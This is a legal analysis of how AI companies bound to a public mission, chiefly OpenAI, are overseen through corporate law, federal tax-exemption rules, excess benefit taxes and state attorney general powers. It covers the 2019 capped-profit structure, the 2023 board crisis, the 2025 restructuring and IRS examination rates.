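# Legal oversight of AI companies bound to a public mission

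## What binds an AI company to a public mission?

Most companies that develop artificial intelligence exist to earn money for their owners. A few have also made a legal commitment to the public. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity, and a charity still controls its business. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. Such organisations have a mission in the legal sense, which is a public purpose written into their founding documents. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The company defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people can.

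An AI company can have several legal statuses tied to its mission at once, under different bodies of law and enforceable by different people. Anyone asking whether a company should lose its status for straying from its mission therefore has to specify which one.

### Corporate form, tax status and promises

The first layer is corporate form, which state law governs in the United States. Founders create a corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation with a state, and a charity's certificate fixes its purpose. OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024), a study of OpenAI's structure, cites a 1963 Delaware decision under which a charitable corporation may use its property only for its charitable purposes. Property restricted in this way forms the organisation's charitable assets, which can include shares,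 rights and control over a business as well as money. The state's attorney general, its chief law officer, supervises charities on the public's behalf.

Tax-exempt status is a separate, federal matter. An organisation applies to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for recognition under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code and explains its charitable purpose, as OpenAI did in September 2016. The IRS checks that the organisation serves some valid exempt purpose. According to Aprill and colleagues, it generally does not require that purpose to match the one in the certificate exactly, and a charity can report a new purpose on its annual return. So a charity founded to make AI safe that later turned to funding hospitals might satisfy the IRS but give Delaware's attorney general good grounds to object.

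A company can also make specific promises in contracts, in agreements with regulators or in public statements. OpenAI's best-known promises are in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. In it, OpenAI commits to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A public statement like this is not obviously binding on anyone, but OpenAI later made the Charter's principles contract terms by writing them into the operating agreement of its business. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) recounts that these principles took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. However, the parties to a contract can usually agree to change its terms.

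OpenAI's stated purpose has differed between documents. The 2015 certificate committed the nonprofit to the research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public, and said it would seek to open-source that technology "when applicable". The sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity comes from amended articles that OpenAI filed on 23 April 2020. On its 2021 tax return, the nonprofit described its mission as *building* general-purpose AI that benefits humanity.

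A charity whose purpose is to build AGI has a reason to outrun its rivals, but one whose purpose is to ensure that AGI goes well might sometimes have a reason to stop. Law professors, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees made this point in Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said in 2019 that the goal was not to be the ones to build AGI. Frazier writes that case law in both states permits courts to consider such remarks. The letter's notes describe a stricter rule for Delaware, where judges look beyond the text of a certificate only if they find it ambiguous.

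### Who owns the organisation, and who can hold it to its mission

A nonprofit corporation has no owners or shareholders. It must spend any surplus on its purpose, and its directors owe a duty to that purpose, which the attorney general can enforce. The attorneys general of Delaware and California both have a claim to enforce that duty at OpenAI, because the nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and almost all of its charitable assets are in California. Rose Chan Loui, who heads a centre for nonprofit law at UCLA, said in Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025) that an attorney general can remove directors who neglect the purpose and appoint new ones. She was less sure about other consequences for directors, saying that penalties are possible but most directors carry insurance.

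A nonprofit may also control a business. Outside investors can then own part of the business and share its profits, but the nonprofit chooses who runs it, and the nonprofit's directors must still serve the charitable purpose. UCLA law professor Jill Horwitz told the Associated Press that this purpose must come first when the nonprofit and business sides conflict (Beaty, 2024, *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure*). An attorney general can enforce that duty against the nonprofit's board and so oversee the business indirectly.

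This kind of control does not require a majority stake. Aprill and colleagues describe a 2004 IRS ruling on a university that set up a teacher-training venture with a video company. Each partner owned half of the venture and chose half of its board, but the university kept the exclusive right to approve the curriculum, materials and instructors. With this and other safeguards in place, the IRS accepted that the venture served the university's educational purpose.

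In a public benefit corporation (PBC), shareholders own the company and elect its directors. Delaware law requires those directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Shareholders can sue over how directors strike that balance, but members of the public harmed by it cannot. *Not for Private Gain* predicts that shareholders will have strong financial reasons to press for profit over the public benefit.

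OpenAI's page *Our structure* describes a PBC as required to advance its mission. Chan Loui calls the PBC form permission to consider public goods, and when her interviewers asked what the commitment meant, she answered, "It's good PR." The statute doesn't fully support either description, because it requires balancing but doesn't put the mission first. A company can add that priority in its certificate or make a charity its controlling shareholder. OpenAI has had a charity above a PBC since October 2025, when its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation can appoint and replace the directors of OpenAI Group, the PBC that runs the business.

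### Mission drift and reclassification

Mission drift is a growing gap between an organisation's conduct and its stated mission, whether or not anyone has broken the law. For example, when OpenAI (2019) announced its new subsidiary, it wrote that it could create the most value by working only on new AI technologies, "not commercial products." By October 2024, ChatGPT had 250 million weekly users and 11 million paying subscribers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in funds at $157-billion valuation* (2024).

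Critics see this as more than a large change of plan. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had turned out to care much less about safety than about profits. OpenAI replied that its mission had stayed the same and only the means had evolved.

But changing plans is not in itself unlawful. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told Beaty that there was no problem as long as OpenAI reported the change on its annual tax returns, which it had. He added that regulators care more about how a board reached a decision than whether it was the best one, and often defer to directors who have nothing to gain from it personally. A board can therefore drift far from its mission through a series of properly made decisions. It can also break the law while serving the mission, for instance if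 directors approve a deal that suits the mission but enriches them on unfair terms.

A mission like OpenAI's also poses a practical difficulty because, as Aprill and colleagues point out, it has no easily measurable outcome. If the purpose were to pass a fixed share of income to the poor, anyone could check the accounts. There is no comparable way to check whether a company is keeping the world safe from AI.

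Reclassification is a change of legal status. One way it happens is at the organisation's own request, which lawyers call a conversion or a restructuring. The main constraint is that charitable assets must continue to serve charitable purposes. If a nonprofit becomes a for-profit company, the new company generally has to pay another charity the fair market value of the assets. Some experts apply the same rule when the nonprofit continues to exist and only transfers assets to its own subsidiary.

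The other way is for an authority to impose the change, most obviously when the IRS revokes a tax exemption. Common grounds for revocation are too much income from unrelated business and too much benefit to private individuals. OpenAI's lawyers guarded against both. For example, they had its main operating company taxed as a corporation so that the company's unrelated income would not count as the charity's own. Revocation ends only the federal tax benefit. The Delaware corporation continues to exist, with the same purpose and the same restrictions on its assets.

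### OpenAI's structure from 2015 to 2024

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) presented itself as a research nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It encouraged its researchers to publish and promised to share any patents with the world. Its co-chairs, Altman and Elon Musk, and other backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI received much less. Not for Private Gain puts donations at $130.5 million, while SiliconANGLE's *Confirming reports, OpenAI details plans to turn into a for-profit company* (2024) gives $137 million in cash and more than $100 million in cloud credits and discounts.

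Nonprofit status did help with recruiting, though. According to Chan Loui, Brockman offered jobs to ten AI researchers at salaries well below what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted because they worried about how the technology would develop and liked the idea of working for everyone's benefit.

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, far more than donors would give. They created what they called a "capped-profit" company, a subsidiary named OpenAI LP that could take money from investors and give employees a financial stake. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

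A cap of a hundredfold return is generous by ordinary standards. It would limit investors' profits only if AGI turned out to be worth vastly more than any existing company, as OpenAI's leaders believed it would.

The nonprofit kept control through OpenAI GP LLC, a small company that it wholly owned. OpenAI GP LLC was the general partner of OpenAI LP, and in a limited partnership the general partner governs while the other partners mostly just invest. OpenAI GP LLC also managed a subsidiary, OpenAI LLC, in which Microsoft came to own 49 percent. The nonprofit's board could therefore direct the whole group, even though the nonprofit was probably not entitled to most of the profits. Aprill and colleagues infer from a tax return disclosure that the nonprofit's interest in OpenAI LLC was 50 percent or less.

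Other safeguards supplemented this control. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors signed documents warning that the company might never make a profit and that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the arrangement kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission and that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors.

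Six months later, on 17 November 2023, the board used its power and dismissed Altman. OpenAI (2023) said it did so because he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which hindered their work. Three of the four remaining directors were independent and held no equity. Almost all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to quit, and Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman jobs. PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023) reported that by the night of 21 November the company had agreed in principle to take Altman back under a new board. Only Adam D'Angelo stayed on from the old board. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer.

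The board had the legal authority to dismiss the chief executive and used it, but the journalist Bethany McLean, who co-hosts the Chicago Booth podcast, concluded that it had been toothless. It had no hold over the employees, and if they had left, it would have controlled very little. Many of them also stood to gain financially from a company then worth $80 billion to $90 billion, and Aprill and colleagues suggest that their protest might have meant more without that interest.

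Still, the episode was not simply a conflict between mission and profit. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, not about slowing down OpenAI's work.

Investors also objected that they held rights to a share of OpenAI's profits instead of ordinary stock, with a cap on what they could earn and little say in how the company was run. In October 2024 they invested another $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, this time on the condition that OpenAI change its structure within two years.

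Press accounts differ on what would happen if OpenAI did not restructure. According to The Star's *OpenAI closes $6.6 billion funding haul with investment from Microsoft and Nvidia* (2024), investors could take back their money or renegotiate the valuation. Verdict reported that the money came as convertible notes, a form of debt that would turn into shares only if OpenAI became a profit-driven company and removed the caps. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported that OpenAI would have to repay the full amount plus 9 percent interest. OpenAI later confirmed in a court filing, quoted in Not for Private Gain, that investors in recent rounds had insisted on terms such as a right to redeem their money with interest if the company failed to simplify its capital structure.

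At 9 percent, the interest would come to almost $600 million a year, and the company was already losing about $5 billion a year. The nonprofit's directors could still legally put the mission ahead of the investors, but if they kept the existing structure, they might now have to repay those investors $6.6 billion.

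## Does tax-exempt status already depend on conduct?

Tax-exempt status already depends on conduct in the sense that the IRS can revoke a charity's exemption if its activities are not charitable enough, even if its founding documents are impeccable. A charity that puts its investors ahead of its purpose therefore risks its federal tax exemption as well as trouble with its attorney general. However, the IRS judges activities against broad categories of charitable purpose and limits on private gain. It does not generally check whether an organisation has kept to its own mission, and it examines very few organisations each year.

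### The organisational and operational tests

Section 501(c)(3) covers organisations that exist exclusively for certain purposes, including charity, science and education. A Treasury regulation, *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019), defines this requirement through an organisational test and an operational test, and an organisation must pass both.

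Under the organisational test, an organisation's founding documents must limit it to exempt purposes and dedicate its assets to them, so that if it closes, its money goes to another charity or to government instead of to members or shareholders. An organisation with defective documents fails the test even if it behaves well. OpenAI's 2015 certificate had the right language. *Petition for Attorney General Action* (Blackwell, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025), a complaint about OpenAI from California nonprofits, notes that the certificate "irrevocably dedicated" the corporation's property to its purposes and barred any private person from benefiting from its income or assets.

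The operational test requires an organisation to engage primarily in activities that accomplish exempt purposes, and no more than an insubstantial part of its activities can serve anything else. In the leading case, Better Business Bureau v. United States (1945), the Supreme Court refused an exemption to a group that educated the public about fraud but also promoted the interests of local business. The Court held that a single non-exempt purpose, "if substantial in nature, will destroy the exemption", however many exempt purposes accompany it.

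The IRS revokes exemptions on this ground. In *Determination Letter 202052041* (2020), it revoked the exemption of an organisation that spent most of its effort on hockey road trips, tailgates and watch parties. The IRS looked at the money spent and the number of events, and concluded that the events were social activities for the participants' own benefit.

Few cases are that easy, because "insubstantial" has no fixed threshold. Nonprofit Law Blog's *501(c)(3) Operational Test* gives the example of a charity that devotes 90 percent of its resources to exempt work but earns 90 percent of its income from other activities. The post argues that the use of resources, including staff time, matters most, but acknowledges that IRS guidance has varied.

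Under Treasury regulations, a charity can run a substantial business and keep its tax exemption if the business furthers its exempt purpose and the charity doesn't exist mainly to run an unrelated business. A charity that sold subscriptions to an AI model could argue that the sales spread the benefits of AI. The IRS would then have to decide whether that was the real purpose or whether the charity had become a software company.

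The same regulation is why the IRS tolerates a changed purpose. An applicant that claims to be educational but is in fact charitable still qualifies. So OpenAI's changes to the mission wording in its tax filings don't in themselves threaten its exemption.

One rule comes closer to OpenAI's original promises. An organisation can't qualify as *scientific* if it keeps control of a substantial share of the patents, copyrights, processes or formulae from its research and doesn't make them available to the public on equal terms. The rule allows exclusive licences where nothing else would be practicable. A laboratory that stopped publishing its methods and kept its models secret might well fail this requirement. But OpenAI's certificate describes its purposes as charitable and educational, not scientific, and its business has done most of its research since 2019. Either fact might mean that the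 rule doesn't apply to the nonprofit.

### Private inurement and private benefit

Two further rules limit who can gain from a charity. The rule against private inurement stops insiders, such as founders and directors, from taking any part of the charity's net earnings. The charity can still pay them a fair salary, because they give work of equal value in return. The rule against private benefit also covers outsiders. It allows benefits that are incidental to charitable work, since almost every charity benefits someone privately, such as its landlord.

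The Code of Federal Regulations illustrates private benefit with a museum that exhibits and sells the work of promising local artists, who keep 90 percent of each sale. The trustees are unrelated to the artists, so no insider is profiting, and the exhibitions promote the arts. The museum still doesn't qualify for exemption, because the artists' gains are substantial and more than incidental to its other purposes.

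In another example, a charity exists only to teach a training programme that its president invented. The president's company owns the rights, sets the tuition fees, supplies the trainers and takes over any new course materials when the licence ends. This charity doesn't qualify for tax exemption even if the royalties it pays are reasonable. A fair price is therefore a good defence against a charge of inurement, but the arrangement as a whole may still serve a private business.

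### When a subsidiary's business counts as the charity's own

How these rules apply to a charity with a business depends on the legal form of the business. Tax law attributes a partnership's activities to its partners, so if a charity puts its work into a partnership with investors, the partnership's conduct can determine whether the charity passes the operational test.

Courts have focused on control. In St. David's Health Care System v. United States (2003), a charity had put all its hospital assets into a partnership with a for-profit company. Aprill and colleagues quote the court's view that if a charity keeps control of such a partnership, judges presume that its activities there mainly further exempt purposes. In Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner (1999), the Tax Court warned of private interests controlling a charity's assets and gaining more than incidental benefits from them.

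A corporation is normally a separate taxpayer, even if a charity owns all of its shares. It pays tax on its own profits, and its products don't have to be charitable. Courts can disregard the separation if the corporation is a sham or a mere extension of its parent, but owning shares and choosing directors is not usually enough.

OpenAI used both forms before 2025. Its main operating company chose corporate tax treatment, while OpenAI LP remained a partnership. On its tax return, the nonprofit reported that the partnership agreement put exempt purposes ahead of investors' profits and ruled out activities that would endanger the exemption. Any contract with the nonprofit also had to be at arm's length or favour the nonprofit.

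Since October 2025 the business has been in OpenAI Group, a corporation, so the operational test now applies mainly to what the OpenAI Foundation does, such as making grants, voting its shares and dealing with the company. OpenAI's 2024 return described a charitable programme that cost about $7.7 million, nearly all of it grants. By comparison, investors had just valued the business at $157 billion.

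This separation protects the exemption but also weakens it as a check on the business. If OpenAI Group released a dangerous model, the release would ordinarily be the company's activity, not the Foundation's. The IRS could ask why the Foundation hadn't used its powers to stop the release. But to revoke the exemption, the IRS would have to show that the Foundation was no longer operating for charitable purposes, which is much harder than showing that it made a bad decision.

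### Revocation and the excess benefit tax

Until 1996, the only penalty the tax code specifically authorised when insiders took too much from a charity was revoking its exemption. This often punished the wrong party, because the insider kept the money. Congress then added section 4958, which taxes the person who receives an excess benefit. According to the IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 65* (2024), this tax is generally the only sanction unless the excess is serious enough to call into question whether the organisation still functions as a charity.

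An excess benefit is the value an insider receives beyond what they give in return. The law calls these insiders disqualified persons. They include anyone who was able to exercise substantial influence over the charity in the previous five years, along with their close relatives. Voting directors and chief executives count automatically, as does any company in which disqualified persons hold more than 35 percent of the votes. A director's smaller stake in a supplier wouldn't be enough to make the supplier a disqualified person.

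If a charity pays its chief executive $10 million for services worth $6 million, the excess benefit is $4 million. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions*, the executive owes an initial tax of 25 percent of the excess, or $1 million. The executive must also correct the transaction, which generally means returning the $4 million with interest. If the executive misses the deadline for correction, the Federal Register summary of the law explains that a second tax of 200 percent of the excess applies. This adds $8 million, for a total tax of $9 million. The charity owes none of this, though managers who took part in the decision can owe a separate tax.

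The IRS can also revoke the exemption. It considers how large the overpayments were compared with the charity's real work, whether they happened repeatedly, whether the charity has adopted safeguards, and whether it has tried to recover the money. In one example in the Treasury regulation, a museum loses its exemption because its trustees, all art dealers, spend much of its revenue buying art from themselves at inflated prices. In a variation, the museum keeps its exemption because the entire board resigns a year later and the new trustees end the purchases, adopt a conflict-of-interest policy and hire lawyers to recover the money.

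Repairs count for more if the charity makes them before the IRS discovers the problem, and repayment after discovery is never enough on its own for the charity to keep its exemption. These rules are sensible for dealing with self-enrichment, but they have little to do with a mission like OpenAI's. If directors approved an unsafe product to gain market share, nobody would owe excess benefit tax unless an insider had also been overpaid.

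### Does the tax cover payments by OpenAI Group?

The largest payments to OpenAI's leaders are likely to come from the company, not the Foundation. Section 4958 covers indirect payments from an entity that the charity controls. For a corporation, the IRS guide defines control as owning more than 50 percent of the stock "by vote or value".

The Foundation falls well short by value. It owns 26 percent of OpenAI Group, slightly less than Microsoft's 27 percent, according to *OpenAI Completed Restructuring, Freeing It to Go Public*. Whether it falls short by vote is less clear. Not For Private Gain's *November Update* reports that the Foundation has the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a non-exclusive right to remove them. The Foundation therefore has the entire vote if "vote" means the power to elect the board, but it may have only about a quarter if the word means the votes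 attached to ordinary shares on every subject.

The wording doesn't settle whether the rule includes these payments, but including them would fit its purpose, which is to stop charities from paying insiders through companies they control. It would also fit OpenAI's description of the arrangement. Board chair Bret Taylor wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit".

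The other route is to treat OpenAI Group as an intermediary. The Foundation would have to give the company something of value, and either there would have to be an understanding that the company would pass a benefit to an insider, or the company would have to pass one on without a significant business reason. Ordinary pay for running a large AI business wouldn't meet that test.

Even if the tax does apply to OpenAI Group, it might rarely be owed. Altman would be a disqualified person because he has served on the nonprofit's board within the past five years. But the IRS would compare his pay with what similar enterprises, including taxable companies, pay for similar work. Pay at Google or Meta would therefore be relevant evidence, and a salary that looks extraordinary for a charity can be reasonable by the standards of the AI industry.

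### Public charities and private foundations

Section 501(c)(3) organisations are either public charities or private foundations. Public charities include churches, schools, hospitals and organisations that draw broad support from the public. Private foundations typically get their money from one family or company, and Congress regulates them more strictly because fewer outsiders monitor them. The classification depends mostly on an organisation's type and sources of support, and has little to do with how faithfully it follows its mission.

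Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity. In *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, the tax scholar Ellen Aprill explains why it still qualifies as one after the 2025 restructuring, which some commentators speculated had turned it into a private foundation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* points out that this status exempts it from the rule that private foundations must distribute about 5 percent of their assets each year. On a stake worth $130 billion, that would be $6.5 billion a year.

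An IRS examination could in principle change an organization's classification (Young, 2026, *Tax-Exempt Organizations and the IRS*). If the organization became a private foundation, the excess benefit tax would no longer apply, but separate rules would prohibit most deals with insiders, even at fair prices.

The limit on business holdings would cause the Foundation more trouble. According to the IRS's *Excess business holdings of private foundation defined*, a private foundation can generally hold up to 20 percent of a corporation's voting stock, minus whatever its disqualified persons hold. If the Foundation's votes matched its 26 percent economic stake, it would be at least six percentage points over the limit. The stake is valued at $130 billion, or about $5 billion per point, so the Foundation would have to dispose of roughly $30 billion in shares. If disqualified persons held another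 2 percent of the votes, the limit would fall to 18 percent and that amount would rise to about $40 billion.

That probably understates the problem. If the IRS measured voting stock by the power to elect directors, the Foundation would be far above the 20 percent limit, however few ordinary shares it held. The limit can rise to 35 percent, but only if people unconnected with the foundation have effective control of the company. The Foundation could hardly use this exception while it appointed the entire board.

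Congress created the limit in 1969 because it worried that wealthy families were using foundations to keep control of their companies. OpenAI's structure relies on the same kind of control to protect the public. Reclassifying the Foundation as private would impose stricter rules on insider deals and require a large annual payout, but it would probably also force the Foundation to give up its power over the company. That would be a bad trade for anyone who wants a charity to be able to stop a dangerous AI system.

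### The 2025 dispute over OpenAI's exemption

In April 2025, dozens of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups asked the state's attorney general to investigate and sue OpenAI. Their *Petition for Attorney General Action* argued in part that OpenAI's nonprofit was already violating its federal tax exemption because its work had come to mainly benefit investors.

The petitioners' main evidence was the division of profits. They said Microsoft could receive up to 75 percent of profits until it recovered its investment and 49 percent after that, up to a cap of $92 billion. The nonprofit would get 2 percent during the second period. They added that OpenAI had used tax-exempt donations to build its early technology and was now using that advantage to earn returns for private backers.

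They compared OpenAI to the nonprofit in est of Hawaii v. Commissioner (1979), which taught a self-improvement course under an arrangement with for-profit companies. The Tax Court found that the nonprofit was "simply the instrument to subsidize the for-profit corporations". They also cited Better Business Bureau and argued that OpenAI's commercial purposes alone were substantial enough to destroy the exemption.

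OpenAI's lawyers replied in May with a *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They said the nonprofit had always operated exclusively for its charitable purpose, and that gains for employees and investors did not amount to inurement. According to the lawyers, an independent valuation supported the price at which the nonprofit transferred assets to its business in 2019, and the deals with Microsoft were at arm's length. They said the company needed to offer staff a financial stake to compete for talent. They also pointed to the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the for-profit company behind the Firefox browser.

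OpenAI is right that investors' profits are not automatically inurement. Someone who pays a fair price for a share of a risky business isn't taking the charity's earnings. However, a fair price doesn't rebut the private benefit argument, as the Treasury's training programme example shows. The Mozilla comparison doesn't rebut it either, because the Mozilla Foundation owns all of its main subsidiary. The comparison shows that a charity can own a business, but not how much of the profit it can promise to outside investors.

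The petitioners' case also had a weakness, because the nonprofit at OpenAI had formal control of the business, whereas in est of Hawaii the for-profit companies dictated what the nonprofit did. The petitioners accepted that the 2019 structure was "technically acceptable" because of this control. But they argued that it proved ineffective in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and could not make the decision last. If they are right, their tax argument is fairly strong. If the board could in fact direct the business, the presumption from St. David's favours OpenAI, at least for the part of the group that was a partnership.

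California's attorney general could not settle this, because only federal authorities can revoke a federal exemption. His office had already said that such matters were for the IRS to determine in April 2025, when it refused to let Musk sue OpenAI on the state's behalf. OpenAI quoted that statement in its reply. Federal law keeps tax examinations confidential, so the public can't normally tell whether the IRS has looked into a particular charity.

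### How often the IRS checks

The IRS mostly judges organisations when they apply for exemption. In the 2025 fiscal year, it closed 145,202 applications and approved 88.6 percent of them, according to the *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025*. It recognised nearly 2.1 million exempt organisations in total, including 1.6 million under section 501(c)(3).

The IRS examines very few of them afterwards. MinistryWatch reports that the IRS examined 666 returns in the Form 990 series, the main annual return for nonprofits, in fiscal 2024. The law firm Fox Rothschild calculates in *Rhetoric Aside, Audits of Tax-Exempt Organizations Skyrocketed in FY25* (2026) that these examinations rose by 33.48 percent the following year. That implies about 889 in 2025, still a third fewer than the 1,343 in 2022. Exempt organisations filed about 1.5 million information returns in 2025, so the IRS examined roughly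 one in 1,700.

The figures show that the IRS has no routine way of checking whether most charities still behave as they did when it approved them. They don't give the probability that it will examine OpenAI, because the agency uses data and outside complaints to choose its cases, and a charity with a $130 billion stake in a famous company is an obvious candidate.

Revocation figures support the same conclusion. *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, reports 44 revocations after examination in fiscal 2025 and 56,932 automatic ones, about 1,300 times as many. Revocation is automatic when an organisation fails to file a required return or notice for three years in a row.

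The IRS's capacity to oversee exempt organisations may now be shrinking. Staff in the function that does this work grew from 550 in 2021 to 868 in 2025. Managers credited new hires with the recent rise in completed examinations, while Fox Rothschild attributes it to the current administration's interest in nonprofits, and both explanations could be true. But the 2025 staffing figure included people who were leaving. Across the wider division, which also covers pension plans and government bodies, 723 employees left between January 2025 and January 2026, about 32 percent of the workforce.

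The division has also cut back on compliance checks, which are quicker reviews of particular items on a return. It completed 13,349 in 2021 and 4,622 in 2025. TIGTA reports that the outstanding checks would go to the four employees who remained on that work.

An examination might not cover the questions that matter most for an AI company, either. According to Young, examiners look for consistency between a charity's tax return, governance, accounts and spending on its exempt purpose. They request documents such as board minutes, contracts with insiders and executive pay records. These would help expose self-dealing or a board that never met, but they would be much less useful for judging whether an AI model was safe to release.

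Hospitals are the main exception to occasional checks. Since 2010, federal law has required the IRS to review every tax-exempt hospital's benefit to its community at least once every three years. Reviewers use tax returns and public information and don't contact the hospitals. In 2023, the IRS cut the reviewers' questionnaire from 207 questions to 17. Referrals for full examination fell from 73 in 2021 to none in 2023.

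IRS officials say hospitals have become better at complying. But TIGTA found that the definition of community benefit was so vague that neither hospitals nor the IRS could easily tell whether a hospital was doing enough to justify its exemption. It also found 142 hospitals that the IRS had failed to include in its reviews. A mission such as OpenAI's would be even harder to assess, because it has nothing like a hospital's patients, prices and charity care for an examiner to measure.

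## What can an attorney general demand, and what can a court order?

State attorneys general can examine whether a charity is still pursuing its stated purpose, a question the IRS mostly leaves alone. California's *Government Code section 12588* allows the attorney general to investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purposes in accordance with its founding documents. If it isn't, the attorney general can sue, and a judge can order remedies ranging from a financial accounting to dissolution of the corporation. In practice, though, judges give directors a lot of discretion, and few states have a bureau that works only on charities.

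Federal tax rules can also matter in a state case. Carlson and Calder (2018), both assistant attorneys general, write in the chapter *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets* that directors may breach their state-law duties if their charity breaks the conditions of its tax exemption. So although California's attorney general could not revoke OpenAI's exemption in 2025, he could in principle have sued over any breach of its conditions.

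### Why the attorney general represents the beneficiaries

If a trustee steals from a private trust for two children, the children can sue to protect their own interests. A charity serves a broad purpose, and usually no particular person has a right to its money. The ALI Adviser, a publication of the American Law Institute, explains that common-law courts therefore let the attorney general represent the public as the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust.

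The attorney general's role in overseeing charities comes from English law. According to Carlson and Calder, English courts began enforcing charitable trusts in the fifteenth century, and the attorney general gradually became their main guardian. After independence, American courts rejected this tradition until the Supreme Court accepted it in Vidal v. Girard's Executors in 1844. In most states, only the attorney general can now step in when directors misuse charitable funds.

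OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, who is elected in a state of about a million residents, therefore represents everyone on Earth in any dispute over OpenAI's charitable purpose.

The law professor Evelyn Brody stresses that a nonprofit's assets are not government assets, and that its founders, funders and board choose whom it serves. An attorney general can hold OpenAI's nonprofit to its mission but can't replace that mission with a better one or run the organisation. According to a passage that Carlson and Calder quote, the duty to supervise a charity does not include a right to direct its "day-to-day affairs".

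### A Delaware charity with assets in California

Delaware has authority over OpenAI because OpenAI is incorporated there. Delaware law sets the duties of the nonprofit's directors. The state's attorney general also has a long-standing common-law responsibility to protect the beneficiaries of Delaware charities, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In the Matter of The Stephen A. Marks Foundation, Inc* (2026).

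California's main statute for supervising charities is the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which includes section 12588. In OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), both sides accepted that the Act gives the state primary responsibility for supervising nonprofits formed elsewhere that do business or hold assets in California, and that OpenAI's directors owe their duties under Delaware law. A California investigation could therefore end with a judge in San Francisco applying Delaware law. The California and Delaware attorneys general could also reach different conclusions about the same deal, so they had good reason to coordinate when they reviewed OpenAI's restructuring.

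*Government Code section 12598* makes California's attorney general responsible for protecting assets held by "public benefit corporations". In California, that term refers to a type of nonprofit, not to for-profit PBCs like OpenAI Group. The Act gives California no comparable power over Anthropic, which no charity controls.

### Registration and annual filings

The common law gave attorneys general the right to sue charities but no routine way to find out what charities were doing. In 1943, New Hampshire became the first state to address this with a registration law, and others followed.

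In California, a charity must register within 30 days of first receiving property, under *Government Code section 12585*. The attorney general keeps the register and can investigate to maintain it, under *Government Code section 12584*. Charities must then file periodic sworn reports on their assets. Those with gross revenues of at least $2 million also need an independent audit, according to the California Registry of Charitable Trusts' *Audit Requirements under the Nonprofit Integrity Act* (2004).

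These filings can reveal a missing $5 million or an unexplained loan. They are much less useful for detecting mission drift, because an accountant checks that the figures are right and doesn't assess whether the spending helped humanity.

The attorney general can enforce the Act without first going to court. The *Attorney General Regulations Regarding Administrative Enforcement* allow the office to suspend or revoke a charity's registration, order it to stop a violation, or impose penalties. Under *California Government Code § 12591.1*, anyone who breaks the Act with intent to deceive is liable for a civil penalty of up to $10,000. That amount would make no difference to an organisation with a $130 billion stake in an AI company, though it might worry a small charity.

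### Demands for documents and testimony

Section 12588 also lets the attorney general compel people to testify under oath and produce documents. This power covers any "corporation, or other person", not only the charity and its directors, so an investigator could question an engineer at OpenAI Group or request papers from an investor.

A related provision of the *California Corporations Code* (2009) lets the attorney general examine at any time whether a charity formed in California has "departed from the purposes for which it is formed." The attorney general can then sue to correct the departure. This inquiry is much more specific than the IRS's.

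The First Amendment limits an attorney general's power to demand the names of a charity's donors. California used to require charities that raised money in the state to give the attorney general the names and addresses of their largest donors. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the rule in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) because it could deter people from giving and wasn't narrowly tailored to the state's needs. The vote was 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Divided court invalidates California donor-disclosure rules* (2021). State officials had testified that they rarely used the lists to audit or investigate charities, and the trial court found that the officials could get the same information in other ways.

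That ruling dealt with bulk collection, but a more recent one makes targeted demands harder too. In 2023, New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious nonprofit that opposes abortion. The subpoena covered 28 categories of documents, including the names, addresses, telephone numbers and employers of most donors. Lower courts dismissed First Choice's challenge because no state court had yet ordered it to comply.

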